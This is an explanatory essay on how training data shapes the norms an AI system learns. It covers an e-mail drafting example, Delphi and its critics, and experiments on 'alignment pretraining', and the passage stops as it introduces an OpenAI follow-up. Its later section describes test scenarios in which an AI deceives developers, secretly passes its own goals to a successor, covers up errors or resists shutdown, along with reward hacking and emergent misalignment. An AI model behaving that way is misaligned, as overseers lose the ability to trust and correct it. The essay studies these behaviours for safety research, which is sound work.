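# How training data shapes the norms an AI system learns, and how curation can guard against skewed or unethical ones

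## How a trained system comes to hold norms

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, rather than from instructions written for each case. A training procedure adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs resemble the examples or earn a high score. Besides facts and grammar, the examples show how people treat one another, whom they defer to and what they tolerate, and a model that reproduces the examples well will reproduce much of this too. A norm here is a standard of conduct that a system's behaviour follows, whether or not anyone meant to teach it. Data curation means deciding what goes into a training set, in what proportion, and with what labels and framing, which gives people some influence over the norms a system learns.

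Suppose a firm trains a model on ten years of its own e-mail so that it can draft the next message in a thread. In that archive, junior staff never get to finish answering a client. A client asks a question, a junior replies that she will check the figures and write back by noon, and within minutes a senior colleague sends the client his own answer. No policy tells seniors to do this, and perhaps nobody at the firm has noticed the pattern.

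During training, the model predicts how each thread in the archive continues from its opening, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make the real continuation a little more probable. If seniors cut in at this point in a share q of the threads, and the model gives cutting in a probability p, the average penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. In this archive q is 1, so training pushes p towards 1. Signature lines show who is senior, and the model comes to rely on them because they improve its predictions. It then drafts an interruption whenever a junior has promised an answer. This rule is not written anywhere in the code, so nobody would find it by reviewing the software.

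A less lopsided archive would help less than one might expect. If seniors cut in nine times out of ten, the best estimate of the probability is 0.9, but drafting software that always picks the most likely continuation will write them cutting in every time.

### The stages of training

A modern language model goes through several kinds of training, and different people choose the data for each. Most commercial developers keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, released all the data, code and intermediate versions for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence.

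Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in general text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which its developers selected from a pool of 9 trillion. Most of the text came from the kinds of crawled sources that other open models use, along with a new collection of academic PDFs. Most of the people who wrote this material were writing for other people, with no thought of training a machine. The developers then chose which sources to admit, which duplicates to remove, and which documents to repeat because they scored well on quality. A technical-looking preference for, say, careful academic prose is also a preference for the outlook of people who write that way.

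A pretrained model is not yet an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who can write many characters, or "personas", because predicting a novel or a quarrel on a web forum requires some model of the people in it. On this account, later training selects and refines one persona, "the Assistant", and users then deal mainly with that character. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, say they are unsure how complete the account is. It does explain why the early data matters so much, because later training can draw on the characters found there, including the firm's interrupting manager and every other boss on the web.

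Midtraining continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller, selected body of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, which the team chose to improve code, mathematics and question answering. The team also mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The developers therefore selected documents mainly for capability, and the training data included whatever norms those documents carried. Developers can also add text about conduct at this stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems only at midtraining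 changed how the models later behaved.

All later training is called post-training, and it begins with fine-tuning. The examples are now mostly conversations, each with a request and an answer for the model to imitate, so somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a mixture of 2.15 million conversations from the Olmo project. About 150,000 of these, or 7%, concerned safety. They came from three existing datasets that focus on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic text, rather than on deception or power-seeking by the model itself. Other researchers had therefore chosen the topics of the explicit lessons about conduct, earlier and for their own purposes. The other 93% of the conversations also teach norms, though less visibly, since any answer shows how far to defer to the user and when to correct them. The firm's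 e-mail archive would normally enter at this stage.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, with a judgment of which is better, in place of a single example answer. The judgment may come from human raters or from a second model that imitates them. A common method gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). It then finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices, without taking their reasons into account, and trains the model towards high-scoring answers. Suppose the firm shows its raters two drafts, one that lets the junior handle the client and one that interrupts with the figures. Raters who value speed will pick the second, and the model will learn to interrupt even if the firm has cleaned up its archive.

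In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the result. The Olmo team also applied the method to general chat, where the check is harder to define. Designers choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but the model produces the attempts, and nobody selects the conduct that training strengthens. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners for points and circled to collect them without ever finishing the race. Similarly, an e-mail model whose reward depends on how soon the client gets an answer could learn to talk over juniors without seeing an example of it.

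The stages differ greatly in length. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family took about 56 days, and about 47 of those went to pretraining, midtraining and extending the model to long documents. Developers show such a model the conduct they want from it only after most of its training is over.

### Rules written in and norms drawn from cases

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers, had terms for this long before chatbots. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divided the strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In top-down design, people first settle on principles and then write them into the system. A bottom-up system learns its norms from cases, so nobody has to state a principle. The e-mail model learned this way, although its makers never thought of themselves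 as teaching ethics.

Everyone can read rules that are written into a system, but a machine can have difficulty applying them. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) observed that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none, and that a machine cannot finish calculating an action's consequences because those consequences have no natural end. Even a simple office rule such as "Let a colleague finish before you answer" does not settle when a colleague in an e-mail thread has finished, or whether to interrupt one who is about to quote the client a price that would ruin the firm.

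Learning from cases avoids the need to foresee all this. Wallach (2007) traced such bottom-up approaches to evolutionary theory, developmental psychology and theories of learning. Children pick up a moral sense without a rulebook, but Allen et al. (2006) noted that the process is unreliable enough in humans to raise doubts about relying on it for machines.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, apply the distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches to language models. They treat it as a continuum, with training on human feedback near the bottom-up end and Model Specs, which are written statements of how a model should behave, near the top-down end. They argue that learning can pick up preferences that people hold but cannot formalise, and can adapt as those preferences change. But it needs a great many examples, it offers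 no guarantees, and anyone who can tamper with the data can tamper with the result. They favour combining the two approaches, which many systems already do to some degree. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, acknowledge that whether a given system counts as bottom-up or hybrid depends partly on who is classifying it.

Examples still matter when they are combined with explicit rules. Tennant and colleagues note that if a developer simply puts a written rule into the prompt, the rule works only if the model can reason from a general principle to the situation at hand. A model may have "let colleagues finish" in its instructions, but if its training data contains ten years of interruptions, it has learned that interrupting is normal in an office.

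### What people do and what they ought to do

The firm's archive is an excellent record of how people there behave, and it would be useful to a sociologist studying office hierarchy. Problems start when the firm uses it as a guide to what its software should write. Philosophers separate these two uses. Zhong and colleagues define descriptive ethics as the study of how people actually behave and judge, and normative or prescriptive ethics as the development of criteria for how they should.

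Gabriel argues that a machine learning system cannot become ethical merely by learning from people's existing choices. What people do and what they believe to be right are facts about them, and people can be mistaken, so such facts alone, however many, cannot settle what anyone ought to do. Learning from recorded opinions has the same limit as learning from recorded behaviour. Delphi, a research system that learned to give moral verdicts from a large collection of human judgments, could at best predict what people would say about an act, not whether they would be right.

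This argument can be taken too far, and Gabriel himself allows that there may be good reasons to train AI to identify and understand human values from the bottom up. Allen and his co-authors considered the complaint that psychology confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have, but they thought it premature to design moral machines without regard to how humans come by their morality. Human judgments are also the only large supply of moral examples. Whichever side of that dispute is right, someone has to choose which descriptive data to use and for what, and that choice is prescriptive. Gabriel lists some of the decisions that remain, including whether the data should cover everyone's behaviour or leave out people who are manifestly unethical or unreasonable, and who decides which people those are.

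### Role models and counter-examples

One answer is to give the system a role model, a person or character whose good conduct a curator presents for imitation. Philosophers call this a "moral exemplar". The idea suits virtue ethics, the tradition that asks what a person of good character would do. It also matches an engineering technique called apprenticeship learning, in which a system watches an expert and infers the goals behind the expert's actions. The firm has nobody to copy in its own archive, so it might borrow the threads of a manager at another company who always lets her juniors answer, and train the model on those alone. Gabriel cautions that a moral expert has to exist and that people need a reliable way of recognising one, and here the firm would be relying on the judgement of whoever chose that manager.

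Curators also work with counter-examples, which are training items that show wrong conduct and may or may not be labelled as wrong. The label matters a good deal. If a thread shows a senior cutting in and a note says he should have waited, the model can learn what to avoid. Without the note, it is one more thread to imitate, and the firm's archive consists of thousands of these unlabelled threads.

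A contrast case is a scenario that a curator has changed slightly so that the right verdict changes. If the junior is instead about to send the client another client's confidential file, the senior should interrupt at once. This second thread is useful even if nobody in it has done anything wrong, because comparing it with the first shows which detail changes the verdict.

### Three faults in training data

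The e-mail archive has at least three things wrong with it, and they call for different repairs.

In the simplest case, the data contains wrong conduct. People in the archive treat juniors badly, and the model copies them. The curator can delete the offending threads, label them or outweigh them with better ones, but only if she recognises the conduct as wrong. Recognising it is hardest when everyone in the archive behaves the same way, because nothing stands out.

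The data can also represent too few viewpoints. The archive comes from one firm, and seniors wrote the last message in every thread. It largely leaves out the juniors' views and the practices of firms or countries where people would find the habit shocking, or proper. Tennant and colleagues point out that judgments of whether a system behaved well vary with the person giving feedback, the time and the context. A single group of raters will therefore settle many open questions according to its own views, even if nobody does anything wrong. Deleting bad threads does not fix this, and can make it worse if the deletions follow one person's idea of good manners.

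The remaining fault is that the data fits more than one rule. In every thread a senior interrupts a junior. But suppose the seniors are also the ones who know the client, and that every senior in the archive is a man and every junior a woman. The threads then fit "seniors may interrupt juniors", "whoever knows the client answers" and "men may interrupt women" equally well. The rules' predictions differ only in situations unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. An example is a new senior who has never met the client, writing in a thread where a junior has handled the account for years. Even a scrupulously fair archive could have this problem, because a model can learn the wrong rule from examples of good conduct.

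The ambiguity is wider for language models, because an example may be evidence about the whole character who produced it. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give this response to this input, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. Wrong answers to medical questions could come from a malicious adviser or a sarcastic one. In another experiment they cite, researchers trained a model only on archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. More examples of the same sort would not have shown whether the model should adopt an old vocabulary or an old view of the world. It would have needed examples with one but not the other, such as an old bird name next to the current number of states.

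## Learning right and wrong from collected human judgments

The e-mail model learned from what people did. A developer who distrusts people's conduct can instead collect their opinions about conduct, since a manager who interrupts his juniors may still agree that interrupting is rude. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in an action and Delphi returned a short verdict: "helping a friend" was good, and "helping a friend spread fake news" was bad. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reported more than four million queries from the public. The peer-reviewed account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), includes newer comparisons and a reply to the main criticism.

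### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Jiang and colleagues assembled Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from four existing datasets containing 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations in total. About 1.5 million items came from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Moral Stories, which pairs moral and immoral actions in short narratives, supplied 144,000. Another 28,000 came from Social Bias Frames, a set of social media posts labeled for offensiveness, and 21,000 from ETHICS, a benchmark of clear-cut cases.

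The total is larger than the number of judgments people made, because the team used templates to turn source items into queries and many items yielded more than one. For instance, a program could take the rule about feelings, generate its opposite ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others"), and mark one version as right and the other as wrong. The team also combined actions with situations and intentions, and rephrased statements as questions.

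Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) traced where the situations came from in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. Every source dataset took at least some of its text from the web forum Reddit, and several relied on a section where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied the judgments. In the datasets that record the workers' demographics, the workers were overwhelmingly white and American. Delphi therefore learned from a fairly narrow group's judgments of situations that were largely chosen by people with a quarrel to share on Reddit.

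Some of the judgments are not about morality. Delphi labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", but Talat and colleagues point out that drinking it is unwise rather than unethical. Jiang and colleagues included such cases on purpose, following work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions.

The team started from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 that other researchers had already trained on common-sense questions. Moral verdicts often need such knowledge. For example, judging whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. The team then fine-tuned the model on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. For each situation, the model learned to produce a class (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a phrase such as "it's rude".

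### Scores and failures

Crowdworkers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers on 1,000 situations it had not seen in training. GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model from 2020, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with sample judgments in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without samples. These figures are now dated, and the comparison was not quite fair because Delphi, unlike the general models, had trained on the same bank of judgments that supplied the test.

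Delphi scored 86.9% on an automatic version of the test when trained on a thousandth of the data, and the full set raised this only to 93.2%. Most of what the test measured was either in the model before this training or took very few examples to bring out.

Delphi also handled changes of context that earlier systems could not. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The team wrote 259 situations with details added in this way. Whenever an added detail shifted people's verdict, Delphi's verdict shifted in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it shifted by a matching amount.

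The public soon found worse answers. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors could also easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the site had a disclaimer. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the team itself had noticed Delphi's weakness in judging unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Delphi also called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there find it unclean and offensive.

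These failures have different causes. Delphi mishandled a query about genocide for the sake of jobs, but hardly any annotator would have approved of that, so a better model trained on the same data might well get it right. The answer about India probably reflects gaps in American annotators' knowledge, and a better model trained on the same data would reproduce it more reliably.

To measure prejudice, the team paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. The team treated every rejection as bias, but some may have been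 accurate descriptions of people's circumstances. The original wording can be read as a moral claim or as a description of how people live, and a statement that people in North Korea have a given right is true in the first sense but often false in the second.

### Predicting a divided verdict

Most Norm Bank items carry a single answer, so a reader cannot tell a unanimous judgment from a narrow majority. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, tried to keep that information. They collected 32,766 anecdotes from the same Reddit forum and 626,714 votes from its members on who was in the wrong. In one anecdote, the writer shut the door on an insurance salesman before he could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven voters blamed the salesman. Voters disagreed about other anecdotes, and the model's task is to predict how the votes divide.

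An ordinary classifier gives only one probability per answer, which doesn't show how divided the voters are likely to be. A probability of 0.5 for "the author was wrong" could mean that the voters will almost certainly divide evenly, or that they will probably agree but the model can't predict which way. Lourie and colleagues separated these cases by having the model output a positive number, α, for each answer. Together, the α values define a probability distribution over possible splits (a Dirichlet distribution). The predicted share for an answer is its α divided by the sum of all the α values. With two answers, α values of 50 and 50 give each answer a predicted share of 0.5, and so do values of 0.1 and 0.1. The first pair means that the split is almost certainly close to even, while the second means that it is probably close to unanimous, one way or the other.

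The researchers also estimated the best achievable score, since even a forecaster who knew the exact vote shares could not know how each voter would vote. The language models of the time did poorly on full anecdotes and much better on 10,000 pairs of short actions, where the task was to pick the less ethical one. The researchers suspected that the models had trouble following long stories rather than judging them. Language models have since become much better at following long stories, so the low scores are out of date, but the method for representing disagreement still applies.

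A system built this way could show a user that people are divided, which Delphi's one-line verdicts did not. But it would still be predicting the votes of one forum's members between November 2018 and April 2019.

### An opinion poll that gives verdicts

Talat and colleagues turned that limit into a general objection. Each training example pairs a situation s with a judgment j that somebody gave, and training fits p(j | s), the probability of each judgment given the situation. As with the e-mail archive, the best fit matches the proportions in the data. If 80% of the people sampled would call an act rude, a perfect model gives "rude" a probability of 0.8. The model can at best mimic the population that supplied the judgments. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed version of the critique, adds that the model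 mimics those people as they were when the researchers collected the data.

Raising the score from 92.8% to 100% would not solve this problem, because the score measures only how closely the model's answers match the crowd's opinions.

Delphi returned verdicts such as "it's wrong" rather than reporting that most of its annotators would disapprove. Talat and colleagues argue that any system that issues such verdicts is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. Jiang and colleagues say they released the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgments. Presenting the output as a poll result would answer part of Talat and colleagues' objection, since "most of the US crowdworkers we asked would call this rude" is plainly a description.

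Wording does not help if a developer uses the verdicts to steer another system, and the critics' point about averages matters more in that case. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton found that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the truth. The ox had a true weight, and the errors in individual guesses largely cancelled out, but averaging does not remove a prejudice that most people share. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most people hold in parts of Europe. Moral opinion has often changed because a few people argued against nearly everyone else, and a model fitted to the judgments of a slaveholding society would have discounted those of its abolitionists as noise.

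The objection applies only to how a model that best fits the data would judge situations like those in it. In unfamiliar situations, a model may do better or worse than the crowd would, although nothing in its training favours doing better. Developers can also sample a different crowd. Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, but a sample can be less narrow than the Norm Bank without being fully representative.

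### Being right by luck

Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that even when the crowd is right, a purely bottom-up learner arrives at true moral beliefs only by good fortune, which philosophers call epistemic luck. All its moral beliefs depend on its training data, so they are true only if the data was right. The same procedure would have produced the opposite beliefs just as readily if someone had reversed the labels. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 15 hours, it had both called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism.

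Olson reserves the term "normative knowledge" for beliefs that an agent can correctly trace back to a first principle, such as the worth of a human being. The argument does not apply to conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, because people can learn them only from others and there is no deeper truth behind them that a learner could get right by luck.

Olson proposes a test based on a questionnaire from developmental psychology. A developer first trains a system on ordinary judgments, then on the same judgments reversed, with some invented exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". The system should change its verdict on conventions such as wearing suits, but not on moral matters such as hitting people with a bat. Olson predicts that a purely bottom-up system would fail, but he did not run the test. The test also requires somebody to decide beforehand which verdicts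 may change, using a distinction between morals and conventions that Jiang and colleagues reject.

Much of this also seems to apply to children. A child raised by slaveholders will probably learn that slavery is acceptable, and a child raised by abolitionists will learn that it is not, though neither chose her parents. If a belief doesn't count as knowledge when it depends on lucky teaching, few people have ever known that slavery is wrong, which is hard to accept.

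Olson could reply that children do not learn only from what others tell them. He cites the psychologist Turiel and others, who argued that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions and rely less on authority for the moral ones. He also says that to teach a child not to hit her brother with a bat, he would start with the value of people, which she already understands, and only then explain that a bat does harm. But a child's starting point is also luck, whether it comes from evolution or from having once been hit.

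But the child has other evidence. If someone tells her that hitting is fine, she can still see her brother cry, ask why it is fine, and later meet people who disagree. Delphi's training data consisted of situations and verdicts, with little to show that a verdict was mistaken. The argument from luck is therefore a strong objection to training on bare verdicts, but a weaker one to learning from examples in general, since examples can include consequences, reasons and dissent.

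"Luck" is also an odd word for carefully chosen data. If a curator selects judgments because they are sound, the model's true beliefs are not accidental, even if the model cannot check them. Olson replies that later training could overwrite those beliefs. He wants machines to be harder to corrupt than people, because it is easy to put a machine through millions of bad examples, while doing the same to a person would take years or even lifetimes. That is a good reason to test whether norms survive hostile data, whether or not luck rules out knowledge.

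Olson also raises the objection that his own remedy, having engineers write first principles into a system, still rests on somebody's say-so, with the engineers in the role of God. He takes the objection seriously but answers that very abstract principles depend less on any one society. However, an abstract rule against harm gives a system little guidance until it has some idea of what counts as harm, and Olson expects it to learn that from experience.

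### The Delphi authors' reply

Jiang and colleagues accept that a model trained only on a crowd's judgments will inherit the crowd's prejudices. They point to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. By 1971 he thought that ethics had to "work from both ends", using principles of justice and judgments of cases to correct each other, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The team tried two ways of adding principles to correct the model's judgments.

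One approach was to choose training data to counter bias. The researchers took 78,131 queries from the public demo, most of them about gender, race or another social identity, and had annotators correct Delphi's answers. Adding these corrections to the training data produced Delphi+, which rejected a human right in 0.7% of cases, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. The researchers describe this as an approximation to a top-down rule because they chose the questions, though the answers still came from a crowd. This approach works when the crowd's view is sound but the original data contained too little of it, which the result suggests was partly true here. It could not correct a prejudice that the new annotators shared.

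The other approach was to add rules. Delphi-Hybrid uses ten from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including prohibitions on killing, causing pain and deceiving. It breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole, the parts and several paraphrases, and adds the verdicts that the rules imply. It then searches for a large set of verdicts that do not contradict one another and takes the majority verdict in that set as its answer. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged queries from the demo and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

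The rules had less authority than the phrase "top-down constraint" suggests. The search gave Delphi's verdict on the whole situation a weight of three and a rule's verdict a weight of one, so Delphi's prediction of the crowd's view could outweigh "do not kill". The right answers for the charged queries were themselves majority votes among five annotators.

Delphi's researchers concede the objection's premise, that a model fitted to a crowd's judgments learns the crowd's morality. Their reply also weakens part of their case for the bottom-up approach, which was that it keeps researchers' own values out of the system as far as possible. Choosing Gert's principles, or deciding which queries need correcting, brings those values back in. They say that using Gert's principles is not an endorsement and that other rules would work too, which is true, but someone still has to choose the rules. They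 do not accept the critics' conclusion that the whole project rests on a category error, and their results don't require them to. They also acknowledge that Delphi itself does not complete Rawls's method. The rules never change in response to a case, so any adjustment between principles and judgments is left to the researchers.

### Why more judgments may not help

A developer who accepts the crowd's morality still needs the model to apply it to new situations. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that current training teaches this poorly because of a problem they call the pragmatic dilemma. Language models learn which words and sentences are similar from the contexts they appear in, but the moral point of a situation often depends on things that nobody states, which linguists study as pragmatics. One dataset puts "kicking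 a kid out of his birthday party" and "not telling my mom I smoke weed" in the same moral category, subversion of authority, although their wording has almost nothing in common.

Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort situations into moral categories and, for comparison, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. As they increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000, accuracy on unseen reviews kept rising towards 100%, but accuracy on the moral tasks did not improve with one dataset and rose only slightly with the other. Their explanation is that a model gets a new moral case right only if it has trained on a similar one. They also fine-tuned two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to write judgments. Naming the moral category first improved the results, which they attribute to the same reliance on similarity.

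The flat curves may instead be due to annotators applying the categories inconsistently. Many people, for example, would call throwing a child out of his own party unkind rather than disobedient. With inconsistent labels, no amount of data would bring accuracy near 100%. BERT is also far smaller than current models, and sorting situations into categories is a different task from judging them right or wrong.

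Delphi's results show a similar but smaller effect. Training on a mixture of simple and layered situations ("speaking" and "speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, while training on a set seven times larger with only simple situations gave 87.1%. A curator would probably gain more from adding new kinds of situations, including contrast cases, than from adding another million judgments about familiar ones.

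### Judgments without labels

Delphi's learning curve suggested that the model had already picked up much of this morality before training on the Norm Bank. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested that idea without human labels. They applied a method called Internal Coherence Maximization to four pretrained models with no post-training. The method starts with random labels on a few statements, then repeatedly proposes labels for others. It tends to keep the changes that make each label easier for the model to predict from the rest, and it penalises contradictions.

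On 2,024 Norm Bank statements, the method's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. The chat versions of the same models matched them less often, even with human-labelled examples in the prompt. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on the method's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. The method did less well on utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant, where one model improved only from 52% to 60%.

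The method doesn't use annotators, but its norms still come from people, through the pretraining text. That text may well include some of the Reddit discussions behind these benchmarks. Labels that agree with the Norm Bank still only match the judgments of its crowd, and coherent labels can still be wrong, since consistently prejudiced text could produce consistently prejudiced labels.

The human-rights statements provide a partial check, because the crowd did not set the standard for judging them. Alizadeh and colleagues found an error rate of 4.1% with their method, compared with 9.85% for the chat models and 11.97% for the pretrained models without it. Delphi's error rate on the same statements had been 1.3%. The models and answer formats differ too much for a strict comparison, but Delphi's training data included material chosen to counter social bias, and the new method used no similar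 material.

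## What pretraining text about AI teaches a model about itself

Pretrained models seem to hold much of common morality before anyone trains them on labeled examples, and most of it must come from people writing about people. But some pretraining text is about AI, including novels in which computers turn on their crews, news reports of chatbots misbehaving, and research papers on how a future system might deceive its makers. A model can learn from office e-mail how senior staff treat junior staff, and it may learn from text about AI how AI systems treat people. The text about AI differs from the e-mail because developers later tell the model that it is an AI system.

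In March 2025 the researcher Alex Turner warned that training on text about treacherous AI could make models misaligned, meaning that they act against what developers and users want, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. His hypothesis, self-fulfilling misalignment, is that a model learns from such text how AI characters behave, then behaves the same way when it plays one. If he is right, even essays that warn about dangerous AI could make models more likely to misbehave.

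The proposed mechanism is that a model learns AI characters from stories as it learns any other persona. It can also pick up plain statements, such as an essay's claim that AI systems hide their mistakes, and apply them later even when nobody repeats them. Researchers call this out-of-context learning. When a developer opens a conversation with "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what such a character would do next.

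Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model, meaning one with no post-training, draws from when it acts as a particular persona. Suppose an AI assistant in a story has made a serious error and can either report it or cover it up. If the base model continues the story with a cover-up 45 times in 100, its prior for that persona and that choice is 45% misaligned. The same model's prior for a nurse might be much less misaligned, because it learned about nurses from other text.

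### An experiment with four models

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and only the material about AI differed between models.

The baseline model was trained on unfiltered text. For a second model, the team used a list of banned terms to remove nearly everything about AI. They excluded any document that mentioned HAL 9000, OpenAI or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of the rest. The list was deliberately broad, so it also removed friendly and neutral material, including a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI.

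The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Language models wrote these as news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and film summaries. Each document describes an AI in a high-stakes situation, what it chose to do, and why it rejected the alternative. The AI always behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and always behaved badly in the other's.

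The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. The misaligned action would always help an AI achieve almost any goal, for instance by keeping it running or gaining it resources. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, blogs and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover.

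The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Text about AI in training | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding documents about good AI worked much better than removing nearly all mention of AI. One likely reason is that the filtered training data had few examples of an AI facing such a choice, whereas the added documents often show one considering the bad option and rejecting it. Doing both lowered the base model's rate to 4%, but filtering added little once the models had gone through post-training.

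The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. A model guessing between two options will choose the misaligned one half the time, so the baseline's 45% is close to chance, and 51% is barely above it. The baseline also had the strongest habit of choosing whichever option came first. Because the team averaged over both orders, this habit pulls the baseline's score towards 50% and may explain some of the gap between it and the filtered model. Clearer evidence that bad examples can do harm comes from a further model, which received the misaligned documents only in midtraining. It chose the misaligned option on 67% of the article questions and 60% of the textbook questions, too often to be explained by guessing.

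In a side experiment, the team added classic novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kindly AI companion. These helped far less than the documents about specific dilemmas. Most of a novel is about plot and other characters, and the AI companion rarely has to make decisions such as whether to deceive its developers. The strong results therefore came from documents that closely resembled the test.

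### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training on the 2.15 million conversations described earlier and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt began "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". The model with the aligned documents stayed at 9%, compared with 34% for the baseline. Without that opening line, the figures were 13% and 35%.

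Tice and colleagues conclude that such documents complement post-training. They also tested two existing Olmo models of about the same size that had been trained without the documents. With the same prompt, these models scored 8% and 13%. The comparison is loose because the Olmo models differ in many other ways, including being trained on much more pretraining text. Still, ordinary training seems able to reach a similar score.

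The oddest figure in the table is the 21% for the model trained on stories of misaligned AI, which started out worse than the baseline and ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct makes it easier for post-training to target, and they cite similar findings about keeping toxic text in pretraining. But the safety examples in their post-training were mainly about misuse by users, so it is not obvious what would have targeted the model's own bad conduct.

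The improvement also began too early for this explanation. The model's misalignment rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed, and the team found no obvious fault in its setup. The models also first practised multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so part of the fall may come from learning the format. When the misaligned documents appeared only in midtraining, the effect was in the expected direction, and the model's misalignment rate was 42% after post-training. Each run cost about $35,000, so the team trained only one model per condition, and chance may account for some of these differences.

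Timing made less difference for the aligned documents. A model trained on them only in midtraining finished at 14%, and one trained on them in a short extra stage afterwards finished at 9%. Both used about a tenth as much synthetic text as the model trained on it throughout. A developer could therefore revise the documents and try again without repeating pretraining.

The aligned documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45% when they ran through the whole of pretraining, and to 47% when they came late. The team calls this drop minor, but the model trained on them throughout lost 11 points on two of the tests, which covered school science and everyday physical reasoning. The documents also did not protect the models against later bad training. After the team fine-tuned the four main models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began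 to misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

Choosing between two written options is very different from doing a job with real tools, and models this small could not have done such a job. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model with more realistic tasks.

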